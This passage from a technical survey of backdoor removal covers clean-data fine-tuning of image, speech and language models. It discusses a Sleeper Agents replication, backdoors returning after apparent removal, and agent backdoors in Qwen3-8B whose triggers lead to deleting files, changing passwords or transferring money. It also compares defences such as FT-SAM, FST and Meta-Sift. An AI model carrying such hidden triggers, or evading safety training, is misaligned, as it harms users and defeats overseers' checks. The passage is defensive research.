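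The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, but not always, so a defender can't rely on a jump as a warning. High learning rates don't fully explain the backdoor's return, because it also happened at lower ones. It was much rarer in pirate training. The team doesn't know what causes the return or how to predict it.

Backdoor return makes a single measurement of the ASR unreliable, even for a researcher who knows the trigger. A run that looks successful after 100 steps might look like a failure after 500, or the reverse. Studies of purification should therefore report the ASR throughout training, at the chosen stopping point, and for some time afterwards. A real defender can't choose the right moment to stop because they can't measure the ASR.

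### How much of the sceptical case survives

The replication refutes the idea that safety training generally leaves backdoors in large language models intact. Many people took that idea from *Sleeper Agents*, although Hubinger and colleagues had reported mixed results. The replication also makes the paper's claims about model size and deceptive reasoning hard to rely on for models other than Anthropic's.

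The team doesn't claim that the original results were wrong. They predict that pirate training would also have stopped the planted reply in Anthropic's models, but nobody outside Anthropic can test this. Those were Claude models that had only been trained to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training. The team also couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, and their own comparison suggests that the choice could matter.

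Readers of the replication asked for a version that starts from a helpful-only model, because the original question was whether HHH training can correct a harmful response in a model that hasn't already had HHH training. The team replied that it had seen similar results with other backdoors in Llama 8B, including ones with no harmful content. This suggests that harmful content isn't what makes the backdoor last, but it doesn't replace the experiment readers asked for, since a helpful-only model may have more to learn from HHH data, which could disturb its backdoor more.

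Other parts of the sceptical case still hold. Ordinary HHH fine-tuning failed on four of the five Llama models, and pirate training also failed on one of those four, the 8B model without distillation. The replication didn't include reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it doesn't challenge the finding that adversarial training hid the backdoor. Where pirate training seemed to work, the backdoor came back, so its apparent removal was an example of the false impression of safety that Anthropic warned about.

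HHH fine-tuning worked better on other groups' models. It removed the backdoors from three further sets that the replication team examined, with little loss of ability, though the team gives no figures for them. One set came from Sara Price, whose 2024 work with colleagues concerns triggers based on future events. These models might have been easier to clean because of differences in size or in the amount of backdoor training.

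The kind of trigger could also matter. A model can recognise a fixed tag with a few weights that stay inactive on all other text, so clean training would tend to leave them unchanged. Recognising that a text describes a future event requires general knowledge about the world, which the model also uses on ordinary prompts, so clean training might disturb this kind of trigger more. To test this, an experimenter could plant the same reply in two copies of one model, using a different kind of trigger in each but equal amounts of training, and then give both copies the same HHH fine-tuning.

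### Planting and removing a second backdoor

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, then trained the known backdoor away in the hope that the unknown one would disappear too. They used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, particular languages and formal writing. The planted actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

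Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. Others survived fully or partly, and in some cases the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. When the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the original action never survived unchanged.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model to carry on with the user's task when the second trigger appeared, and the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. The model's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell by about four percentage points. In another version, they trained the model to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action, which worked in 14 of 18 cases.

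Planting several original backdoors together made them more durable. When a model had two to four, planting one more erased only 36% of them. Training away the added backdoor still brought the attack success rate of the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These results weaken the claim that a defender needs the trigger, but they don't show that this method works in general. *Backdoor in the Loop* had tried a similar procedure on a document retriever, and the original backdoor survived. Huang and colleagues also used only one model and one learning rate for the removal. Fine-tuning that model for the same number of steps on ordinary tasks would show how much of the effect depends on the second backdoor.

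Huang and colleagues also examined one repaired model with a method that estimates which words each layer promotes as output. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. The researchers interpreted this as lingering awareness of the trigger. Yet before the repair, such words were also prominent when the model was given a harmless internet address, which did not activate the backdoor. Their presence therefore doesn't show that the repaired model still detects its trigger, or that the harmful action would be easy to restore.

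## How many clean samples are needed

Nearly all the repairs described so far need clean data, and papers usually give the amount as a percentage of the original training set, such as 1% or 5%. This makes it easy to confuse the number of different clean examples, the number of training steps, and the clean set's share of the original data. These three quantities often rise together, so a paper that reports better results with more clean data may not show which of them caused the improvement.

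### Converting the usual budgets

The table converts the clean sets that image-classification papers commonly use.

| Dataset | Share of training data | Clean images | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 1,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 500 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 50 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 2,500 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 2% | about 780 | 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 5,000 | 25 |
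| ImageNet | 3% | about 38,400 | 38 |

A 5% sample contains 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on Tiny ImageNet. Researchers have often chosen sample sizes to protect accuracy. Karim and colleagues used 1% of CIFAR-10, but 3% of GTSRB because it has fewer images per class, and 5% of Tiny ImageNet because accuracy seemed to suffer with less. Min and colleagues raised their share from 2% to 5% on the two datasets with the most classes, also to protect accuracy.

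The share of the data used for fine-tuning has no direct effect on the repair. Fine-tuning computes its gradients only from the clean images, so the number of other images the attacker used doesn't change them. The share mainly affects the amount of computation, since a hundred passes through 5% of the data take about as much as five passes through all of it.

The number of steps depends on the batch size as well:

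steps = passes × (clean images / batch size, rounded up)

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues made 100 passes in batches of 256. That comes to 200 steps with 500 images, 1,000 steps with 2,500 and 2,000 steps with 5,000. Comparisons that fix the number of passes therefore vary the number of steps along with the number of images.

### What more examples can do

Clean data keep the model accurate during the repair, and more examples usually help with that. Removing the backdoor, however, requires the training objective or the data to change the weights that store it.

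The two-weight example from earlier sections can be extended to show this. The weight u handles the ordinary task, and the weight v stores the backdoor, which works at v = 1. Suppose that the best value of u is 0, but each clean example i suggests a slightly different value aᵢ, scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The clean loss on n examples is:

L_clean(u, v) = (1/n) Σ ½(u − aᵢ)²

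Training moves u to the average of the aᵢ, which typically lies about 1/√n from 0. The error is about 0.14 with 50 examples, 0.045 with 500 and 0.014 with 5,000, so a larger clean set gives a more accurate model. But v stays at 1 whatever the size of the set, because the loss doesn't depend on v. If the defender adds a penalty that pushes v away from 1, as D3 does with some of the original weights, the push is equally strong with 50 examples and with 5,000.

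More examples of the same kind can still help if a few of them happen to contradict the backdoor. Suppose that one clean image in 1,000 contains something like the trigger and has the correct label. The chance of having at least one such image is 5% in a set of 50, 39% in a set of 500 and 92% in a set of 2,500. A larger set is more likely to include such images, but it doesn't counteract the backdoor more strongly at each training step, because they make up a thousandth of a set of any size, on average. If no clean image resembles the trigger, as with the bright corner in MNIST, collecting more clean images won't help in this way.

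Whether the model has already trained on the clean images may also matter. Min and colleagues set their clean images aside before training the backdoored model, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as images that the model had already fitted. A model with 94% accuracy misclassifies about 60 of 1,000 new images, and each of those has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss is at least 0.04. On images the model has memorised, the loss can be close to zero. New images should therefore produce larger gradients. This might be one reason why vanilla fine-tuning removed the Blended and SSBA backdoors at a 10% poisoning rate in Min and colleagues' study but not in Zhu and colleagues' study.

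### Results at different sizes

Several papers varied the size of the clean set on CIFAR-10. In the table, the figures for vanilla fine-tuning and FT-SAM are averages over ten attacks, and those for D3 are averages over BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The NGF figures are for BadNets only. All of these attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. The FST figures for 1,000 images are averages over 19 tests at lower poisoning rates.

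| Method | Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | none (before repair) | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| | 500 | 91.1% | 48.3% |
| | 2,500 | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| | 5,000 | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| FT-SAM | none (before repair) | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| | 500 | 90.4% | 2.2% |
| | 2,500 | 92.1% | 2.5% |
| | 5,000 | 92.5% | 2.3% |
| NGF | none (before repair) | 93.0% | 100% |
| | 50 | 86.8% | 6.9% |
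| | 100 | 86.9% | 4.7% |
| | 250 | 87.1% | 4.6% |
| | 350 | 87.7% | 2.5% |
| | 500 | 88.3% | 1.9% |
| FST | none (before repair) | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| | 50 | shown only in a graph | below 2% |
| | 1,000 | 93.1% | 0.5% |
| D3 | none (before repair) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| | 2,500 | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Cutting FT-SAM's clean set from 5,000 images to 500 hardly changed its ASR but lowered accuracy by about two points. It also reduced training from 2,000 steps to 200, which was evidently still enough to remove the backdoors. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied D3's clean set from 1% to 10% of the training data. D3 still worked with the smallest set, but accuracy fell as the set shrank, which they attribute to overfitting.

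FST's result with 50 images, or about five per class, is the most striking. Min and colleagues credit the fixed length of the classifier's weights, which reduces the number of possible solutions. With 50 images, though, FST's usual ten passes over the data would amount to only ten training steps. In ten steps, FST's penalty would push the classifier by only about 0.08 times the length of its old weights, compared with 1.4 times in the 80 steps that 1,000 images allow. If the experiment did use ten passes, the penalty can have contributed little, and most of the effect must have come from starting with a random classifier. If it used more, the result shows that FST needs few different images, though it may still need many training steps.

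Vanilla fine-tuning improved with more data on average, but not consistently. Going from 500 images to 5,000 lowered the ASR from 98.9% to 69.2% for LF and from 94.9% to 65.3% for SSBA, but only from 88.0% to 77.2% for Blended. Results for the Trojan attack were already erratic with the larger sets, and its ASR was still 99.7% after fine-tuning on 500 images. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so we can't tell from these results whether the extra images helped.

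### Changing examples and steps separately

Karim and colleagues trained the final layer for long runs while keeping the clean set at about 500 images, so their results come close to isolating the effect of the number of steps. The table adds two more attacks to the BadNets and Blended results given earlier.

| Attack | ASR after 100 passes | ASR after 2,500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3% | 82.3% |
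| Blended | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| Trojan | 96.3% | 86.2% |
| Input-aware | 93.6% | 57.1% |

Clean accuracy differed by no more than about a point between the short and long runs. The extra steps nearly removed the Blended backdoor without any new images, but they had much less effect on BadNets and Trojan. A defender who saw only the clean accuracy could not tell these cases apart.

The NGF results in the earlier table may separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training steps. The paper describes each pass as a single update based on the whole clean set, so 100 passes always take 100 steps. Increasing the clean set from 50 images to 500 lowered the ASR by five points and raised accuracy by 1.5 points, with no extra steps if the experiments followed that description. More examples seem to have helped, though only modestly and against a single attack.

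Even papers that use the same number of images and passes can reach opposite conclusions. Zhu et al. and Karim et al. both applied vanilla fine-tuning to a PreAct-ResNet18 with about 500 clean images, 100 passes, a learning rate of 0.01 and a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Attack | Accuracy lost, Zhu | ASR, Zhu | Accuracy lost, Karim | ASR, Karim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.6 points | 6.1% | 7.0 points | 4.9% |
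| Blended | 1.4 points | 88.0% | 6.5 points | 4.8% |
| SSBA | 0.8 points | 94.9% | 7.4 points | 6.8% |
| Trojan | 0.9 points | 99.7% | 7.4 points | 3.8% |
| WaNet | 0.2 points | 9.8% | 5.6 points | 5.8% |

The fine-tuning in the second paper was clearly more disruptive, because it removed far more of the backdoors and reduced accuracy far more. Smaller batches could explain this, since they would fit more steps into the same 100 passes. The two groups may also have planted their backdoors differently. Whatever the reason, 500 clean images were enough for vanilla fine-tuning in one paper but not in the other.

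The sharpness-aware results differ too. When Karim and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, using SAM lowered the ASR from 4.9% to 3.9% for BadNets and from 4.8% to 2.7% for Blended. SAM could add little because vanilla fine-tuning had already removed most of the backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Blended's ASR was 88.0% after vanilla fine-tuning and 3.0% after FT-SAM with 500 images.

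### Accuracy depends on more than the clean set

Fine-tuning on a small clean set also lowers the accuracy of a model without a backdoor. When Karim and colleagues applied vanilla fine-tuning to such a model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.3%, a loss of 2.9 points, while the 13 backdoored models lost 6.0 points on average. With NGF, the clean model lost about 1.1 points and the backdoored models lost about 3.3 on average. The comparison is rough because the clean model started with higher accuracy than any of the backdoored ones, but it suggests that a good part of the loss would happen even without a backdoor.

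The poisoning rate also affects how much accuracy is lost. The same paper tested stronger versions of the Blended attack, still with about 500 clean images. Vanilla fine-tuning kept the ASR below 8% at every poisoning rate, but the loss of accuracy grew quickly as the rate rose.

| Poisoning rate | Accuracy before | After vanilla fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.1% | 87.6% | 6.5 points |
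| 25% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 17.5 points |
| 35% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 21.5 points |
| 50% | 83.3% | 55.7% | 27.6 points |

At a poisoning rate of 50%, NGF lost only 6.9 points of accuracy, possibly because it doesn't change the feature extractor, whereas vanilla fine-tuning adjusts the whole network on 50 images per class. A clean set that preserves accuracy at one poisoning rate may therefore be far too small at another, and the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate.

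### Large clean sets that left the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even with plenty of clean data. The best evidence comes from the super-fine-tuning experiments, where ordinary fine-tuning on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images barely weakened the Blended backdoor. Using a higher learning rate on the same images sharply reduced the attack success rate.

Wei and colleagues also used all their clean samples when they traced the path of vanilla fine-tuning, and the backdoor loss stayed low for WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA. In their main results, however, vanilla fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images reduced the ASR to 17.1% for WaNet and 1.7% for Input-aware, although SSBA stayed at 74.8%. More data should not have made WaNet and Input-aware harder to remove, so the learning rate, the number of passes or the backdoored models themselves probably differed between the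 two experiments. This is another sign that the number of images matters less than how the defender trains on them.

Outside image classification, *Backdoor in the Loop* reports a similar result for a poisoned search retriever. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document, fine-tuning for five passes through 27,500 clean examples left the backdoor as effective as before. The system's F1 score with the trigger present went from 25.62% to 25.46%, whereas a successful repair would have raised it. The clean set was 11 times the size of the one usually used for CIFAR-10.

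These failures all involve the ordinary task loss. Large clean sets may still be useful, because a defender with more data can raise the learning rate or strengthen the penalty further before accuracy drops.

### Clean data for checking the repair

A defender also needs to hold out some clean images from fine-tuning to measure how much the repair lowers the model's accuracy. Researchers usually measure accuracy on a standard test set, which for CIFAR-10 contains 10,000 images, but a defender with only 50 clean images can't do this.

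If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n new images is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with 92% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is 3.8 percentage points with 50 test images, 1.2 with 500 and 0.5 with 2,500. Testing the original and repaired models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but with 50 images, one changed answer still moves measured accuracy by two points.

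Accuracy on the clean set can be a poor guide for choosing a method's settings. In D3, values of λ that nearly removed the Blended backdoor gave almost the same accuracy as values that left much of it in place, and no realistic clean set could detect such a small difference. A defender with few images would do better to fix the settings in advance, using similar models with known backdoors, than to adjust them on the clean set. FST may work with 50 training images, but confirming that the repaired model is still usable takes many more.

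### An experiment that would separate the factors

To find out how much clean data a repair needs, an experimenter would have to vary the number of examples, the number of steps, the learning rate and the poisoning rate independently. Riaño and colleagues' world-model sweep comes close, because it combined three learning rates with two amounts of clean data and included a clean control. But it didn't vary the number of examples separately from the number of steps, or test different poisoning rates.

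A small version on CIFAR-10 could use:

- 50, 500 or 5,000 clean images
- 200 or 2,000 steps, with the same batch size throughout
- learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1
- poisoning rates of 0, 1% and 10%, with the models at 0 serving as clean controls

Testing all 54 combinations with three random seeds would take 162 runs. A batch size of 50 images would let even the smallest set fill a batch. The runs would process about 8.9 million images in total, equivalent to 178 passes through the full training set, which is less than training two models for 100 passes each. The experimenter would also need to train nine starting models, three for each poisoning rate, and repeat the whole experiment for each attack and defence.

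The clean images should come from outside the original training data, and the experimenter should record the ASR throughout each run. If the ASR falls as the number of images rises while the steps and learning rate stay the same, variety in the clean data helps to remove the backdoor. If it falls only with more steps or a higher learning rate, a defender can make up for a small clean set by increasing either one, until the model loses too much accuracy. The experimenter could estimate that limit by measuring how much accuracy the clean controls, which have no backdoor, lose at each setting.

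## Where the clean samples come from

Researchers usually get a clean set by setting aside part of a benchmark they already trust. A real defender has to obtain one, and Wei and colleagues list four ways to do so: buying data from a trusted provider, generating it, collecting it online, and cleaning a dataset that may contain poison.

Where a defender can get clean samples depends on how they got the model. Someone who downloaded it rarely has the training data and must find clean samples elsewhere. Someone who trained it on data from an untrusted supplier still has that data, and most of it is clean, but they don't know which part.

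### Images from other sources

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* compares several sources of clean data. The researchers trained backdoored classifiers on 95% of a benchmark's training images, then repaired them with clean sets 5% the size of the original training set. For CIFAR-10, they used the held-out 5%, images with altered brightness, images from generative models, and external photographs from ImageNet, shrunk to the right size. The table shows clean accuracy after repair for models backdoored with the BadNets attack. For the last column, the researchers first adjusted the external images with guided input calibration.

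| Defence | Held-out | Altered brightness | Synthetic | External | External, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| FST | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% | 84.4% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 79.9% | 84.0% |
| ANP | 89.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 86.5% |

After vanilla fine-tuning, accuracy was 2.5 points lower with synthetic images than with held-out ones, and 12.3 points lower with external images. With ANP, a pruning defence that changes the model less, external images lowered accuracy by only 6.3 points. All of these figures come from the CIFAR-10 test set, so a user whose own inputs look more like the external photographs might lose less accuracy.

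The ASR was below 3.3% after every repair in the table, but the attack there was BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, which is easy to remove. Blended was harder to remove, and FT-SAM with external images left its ASR at 10.1%, with a clean accuracy of 80.5%.

Synthetic images did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. FT-SAM with synthetic images left accuracies of 15.4% for BadNets, 18.6% for Blended and 22.0% for Input-aware. With real images, FT-SAM averaged 52.2% in Zhu and colleagues' tests on the same dataset. The ASR with synthetic images was below 2% for all three attacks, but a model that gets about four out of five ordinary images wrong may have lost its response to the trigger as part of a general loss of accuracy.

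Unseen images can sometimes remove a backdoor more effectively than training images. The experimenters also tried clean images from the model's own training set, assuming perfect knowledge of which ones were poisoned. These preserved accuracy best with every defence, but vanilla fine-tuning on them struggled to remove Blended, and unseen images worked better. The paper suggests that unseen images move the weights further from their original values, which fits the view that a backdoor survives when the loss on clean data is already low. However, the benefit wasn't consistent, and for attacks that training images already removed, unseen ones sometimes raised the ASR.

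### Adjusting images to suit the model

Guided input calibration changes each image x slightly so that the backdoored model f classifies it more confidently as its true label y:

min over g of Σ L(f(g(x)), y), subject to ‖g(x) − x‖ ≤ δ

Here g(x) is the adjusted image and δ limits the change. In the experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 0.1. On Tiny ImageNet, calibration raised FT-SAM's accuracy with synthetic images to between 39.6% and 45.0%, well below the results with real images.

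The method relies on a model the defender doesn't trust. For an image in the target class, adding something like the trigger would also make the model more confident. The limit δ is meant to prevent this, and the paper reports that the adjusted images don't resemble poisoned ones.

Its theoretical guarantee is weaker. For a two-class model, a theorem bounds the distance between the features of an adjusted image and those of a training image that the model classifies with the same confidence p:

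distance² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) · [log((1 − p)/p)]²

M is the largest possible length of a feature vector, and W is the classifier's weights. If M is 10 and ‖W‖ is 1, the features can never be more than 20 apart. The bound is still 17.8 at 99% confidence and 7.8 at 99.99%. The training image could also be poisoned, since the model is confident about poisoned images too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that calibration moves an image towards the backdoor.

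Calibration also lowers the loss on the clean set, so fine-tuning changes the weights less. The paper acknowledges this trade-off, but the effect was small in its tests, where the attack success rate after FST on external images rose from 0.3% to 1.0%.

### Speech from other speakers

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in speech models whose trigger is one person's natural voice. When that person speaks, the model writes "I am hacked" instead of transcribing the words. The researchers planted the backdoor in Whisper-medium, a transcription model from OpenAI, and in a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio directly.

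They then fine-tuned the models on clean speech from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, and VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices from which the attack had also drawn recordings. The table gives the ASR for two target speakers.

| Model | Target speaker | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the speaker | VoxCeleb with the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
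| Whisper-medium | Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Clean speech from a different setting was enough to remove the backdoor from Whisper, even without the target speaker's voice. Fine-tuning Qwen on VoxPopuli lowered the average attack success rate only from about 46% to 32%. VoxCeleb worked better, perhaps because its recordings are closer to those the attacker used. Including the target speaker in the clean data removed the backdoor every time, as expected, since those recordings pair the trigger with the correct transcript. But a defender who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger could include that speaker only by luck.

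The difference between the models may come partly from how much the attack damaged them. Whisper's word error rate on VoxPopuli, the share of words it gets wrong, was 12.5% before the attack. Afterwards it averaged 14.9% with Patel as the target and 15.7% with Watts. Qwen's error rate rose only from 13.8% to 14.6% with a third target, Judi Dench. Whisper therefore probably had more errors that clean VoxPopuli speech could correct. If so, the choice of clean data matters most when the attack has done little damage to ordinary performance.

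Two speakers are too few to settle this, and the attack varied a lot between training runs. Krčo and colleagues give no word error rates after the clean fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much the fine-tuning lowers ordinary accuracy.

Clean data may also work without human labels. VoxCeleb has no reference transcripts, and in the Whisper experiment a larger Whisper model transcribed the ordinary speech in the attack data. The clean fine-tuning data was presumably labeled the same way. If so, recordings with machine-made labels were enough to remove the Whisper backdoors. The labels should come from a separate model, because a backdoored model would learn almost nothing from its own answers, even though it can label clean inputs about as accurately as a normal model.

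### How much poison a clean set can contain

Selecting examples from the suspect training set avoids the problem of unfamiliar data, but the selection may include some poisoned examples. If 1% of 1,000 selected examples are poisoned, each pass trains the model on ten triggered examples with the attacker's label. Over 100 passes, it trains on such examples 1,000 times.

While the backdoor works, these ten poisoned examples have almost no loss and therefore almost no effect. They begin to matter when the repair starts to succeed. If the model gives the attacker's label a probability of only 0.1%, each poisoned example has a loss of 6.9, and together they add 0.069 to the average loss. The 990 clean images may add less than that in total if the model has memorised them.

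In the earlier example where the weight u handles the ordinary task and the weight v stores the backdoor, the loss becomes:

L(u, v) = 0.99 · u²/2 + 0.01 · (v − 1)²/2

The clean examples have no effect on v, so nothing counteracts the poisoned examples. Suppose a defence has brought v down to 0. With the learning rate and momentum that Zhu and colleagues used, each further step of fine-tuning would close about 0.1% of the remaining gap between v and 1. After 1,000 steps, v would be back at about 0.63.

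Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how poisoned images in a supposedly clean set affect two defences, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse. They used 1,000 images of German traffic signs and a BadNets attack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4%. I-BAU reduced the ASR to 12.6% with a clean set, but only to 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned. Neural Cleanse reduced it to 18.8% with a clean set and 62.7% with 30 poisoned images. Both defences retrain the model on the set after adding reconstructed triggers to some of the images. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds triggers to fewer images, so the poisoned ones can more easily outweigh them.

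They didn't test vanilla fine-tuning. The closest evidence on it comes from Li and colleagues' experiments on evolving models, where poisoning 0.05% of each later update was enough to keep a backdoor working. However, that poison only had to maintain an existing backdoor, not restore one that a defence had removed.

An example reinforces the backdoor only if it contains the attacker's trigger and has the attacker's label. A mislabelled photograph from an unrelated website may reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, but it is unlikely to reinforce the backdoor. Data from an independent source can therefore be safer than the original training set, even if its labels are less reliable.

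### Why human inspection isn't enough

People who check examples by hand can miss many of the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and showed each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with their labels. In every set, 10% of the images were poisoned. The inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed both the image and the label, and more than 86% when it had left the labels correct. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

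At these rates, about 1.3% of the images that pass inspection would still be poisoned in the first case, and 9.5% in the second. Even the lower figure means 13 images in 1,000, more than the eight that defeated I-BAU. The images were only 32 pixels wide, though, and people might do better with larger ones.

### Selection with Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, which relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean examples does badly on poisoned ones. The method looks for the split of the dataset where training on one part gives the highest loss on the other.

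If two of ten images are poisoned, a model trained on the eight clean ones might have a loss of 5 on each poisoned image, giving this split a score of 10. If two clean images are held back instead, a model trained on the other eight might have a loss of 0.1 on each, for a score of 0.2, so the split with the higher score is the one that holds back the poisoned images.

Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example zᵢ a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves:

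max over v of Σ (1 − vᵢ) · L(θ*(v), zᵢ), where θ*(v) minimises Σ vᵢ · L(θ, zᵢ)

The weight determines how much an example counts in training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Make a second pass in small batches. For each batch, take a trial training step and use the result to adjust a small network that turns an example's loss into a weight. Then take the real step with the new weights.
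3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds, to get several pairs of classifier and weighting network.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, and have each pair assign it a weight.
5. Average the weights and keep the images with the highest ones in each class.

Zeng and colleagues tested automatic selection on CIFAR-10 with twelve poisoning attacks, not all of them backdoors, choosing 100 images per class. None of the 1,000 selected images was poisoned under any of the attacks. In the BadNets test with a single target, about a third of the images labelled as the target class were poisoned, so 100 chosen at random from that class would have included about 33 poisoned images. Five older automatic methods often did worse than random selection.

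The selected images also worked well in actual repairs. On traffic signs, the ASR across five attacks was 15.0% to 17.6% after Neural Cleanse and 4.5% to 10.7% after I-BAU. Nine of these ten results were slightly lower than with randomly chosen clean images. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the selected images are more consistent, which helps these defences reconstruct triggers.

Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for most repairs but too little to train a good model from scratch. The method also assumes that fewer than half of the examples in each class are poisoned. Zeng and colleagues tried two attacks designed to evade it by adding noise to the poisoned images, and the top 1,000 images remained clean both times.

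Another drawback is that Meta-Sift tends to select images that are easy to classify, and the backdoored model has already trained on them. The model's clean loss on these images should therefore be low, and vanilla fine-tuning tends to fail when clean loss is low. The images are better suited to defences such as I-BAU, because those defences generate their own difficult examples.

### Selection and last-layer tuning with PAD-FT

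*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) uses a simpler rule. It runs the backdoored model on its training set and keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total. The loss is the average of the usual cross-entropy and a version that swaps prediction and label, which is more robust to wrong labels.

Next, they cap the activations in each layer, because triggers tend to cause unusually high ones. They choose the lowest caps that leave the model's outputs on the selected images nearly unchanged. This step only compares the capped model's outputs with the original model's, so it would also work with unlabelled images. Finally, they fine-tune only the last layer, training it to predict the labels and to give consistent answers when an image is flipped or its brightness or contrast changes.

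The table averages their results for BadNets, Blended and WaNet at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

| Dataset | Measure | No defence | After capping | After tuning the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 92.3% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 96.5% | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 69.9% | 64.6% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ASR | 92.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, tuning the last layer more than halved the remaining attack success rate with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, capping had already disabled the backdoors, and tuning on only 25 images per class lowered accuracy by another 6.5 points. Overall, the method lowered accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. FT-SAM and D3 lost far less accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean sets of the same size.

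Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the selected images were poisoned. A backdoored model fits poisoned images well, and Zeng and colleagues note that early in training these images usually have lower loss than clean ones. Selecting the images with the lowest loss could therefore favour poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about half the CIFAR-10 images with the target label are poisoned, so even a random choice of 250 from that class would include about 125, or 5% of the whole selection. Xu and colleagues found that the ASR rose again when they selected more images, and they attribute this to poisoned images.

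### Training a new model instead

A defender who has the whole training set can train a new model instead of repairing the old one. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that clean samples are often impossible to obtain, and they train a replacement using the poisoned dataset. They found that small perturbations change a backdoored model's answers to poisoned images less easily than its answers to clean ones, so they first use this test to pick out a few images that look clean.

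Pu and colleagues then make the backdoored model forget those images and retrain it on the rest, which strengthens the backdoor and weakens performance on the ordinary task. They train a new model on the images that this one misclassifies, which are probably clean. Finally, they relabel the remaining images and use those for fine-tuning as well. They report an average ASR of almost zero against eight attacks, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

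This makes selection harder than in Meta-Sift, because training the new model requires most of the clean images, not just the easiest 1,000. It also takes a full training run, which fine-tuning is meant to avoid. This method, Meta-Sift and PAD-FT all select examples from the original training data, so someone who has only downloaded the model can't use them.

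## Clean fine-tuning of language and multimodal models

In language models, the content of the clean data can matter more than the amount. In one set of experiments, 2,000 examples that trained a model against the attacker's chosen response did more to remove a backdoor than billions of tokens of ordinary web text. Much as with image classifiers, results vary widely between attacks, and fine-tuning that removes a backdoor often damages the model as well.

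### What changes when the output is open-ended

A backdoored language model can respond to its trigger with any text, rather than a single target label. The output might be gibberish, a fixed phrase, a copy of the user's prompt or a helpful answer to a harmful request. The experimenter therefore needs a rule for deciding whether the attack worked, and the ASR depends on that rule. A simple text search can detect a fixed phrase, but judging whether a model complied with a harmful request takes a second model as a grader. Models without a backdoor also sometimes comply with harmful requests, so the comparison with an unpoisoned model matters more than the raw ASR.

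Some of the repairs have no direct equivalent for language models. Linear probing and feature shift tuning retrain or replace a classifier that has one weight vector for the target class. A language model's last layer has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the attacker's response usually consists of the same tokens as ordinary text. A defender who replaced this layer with random weights would have to train the model to generate text again.

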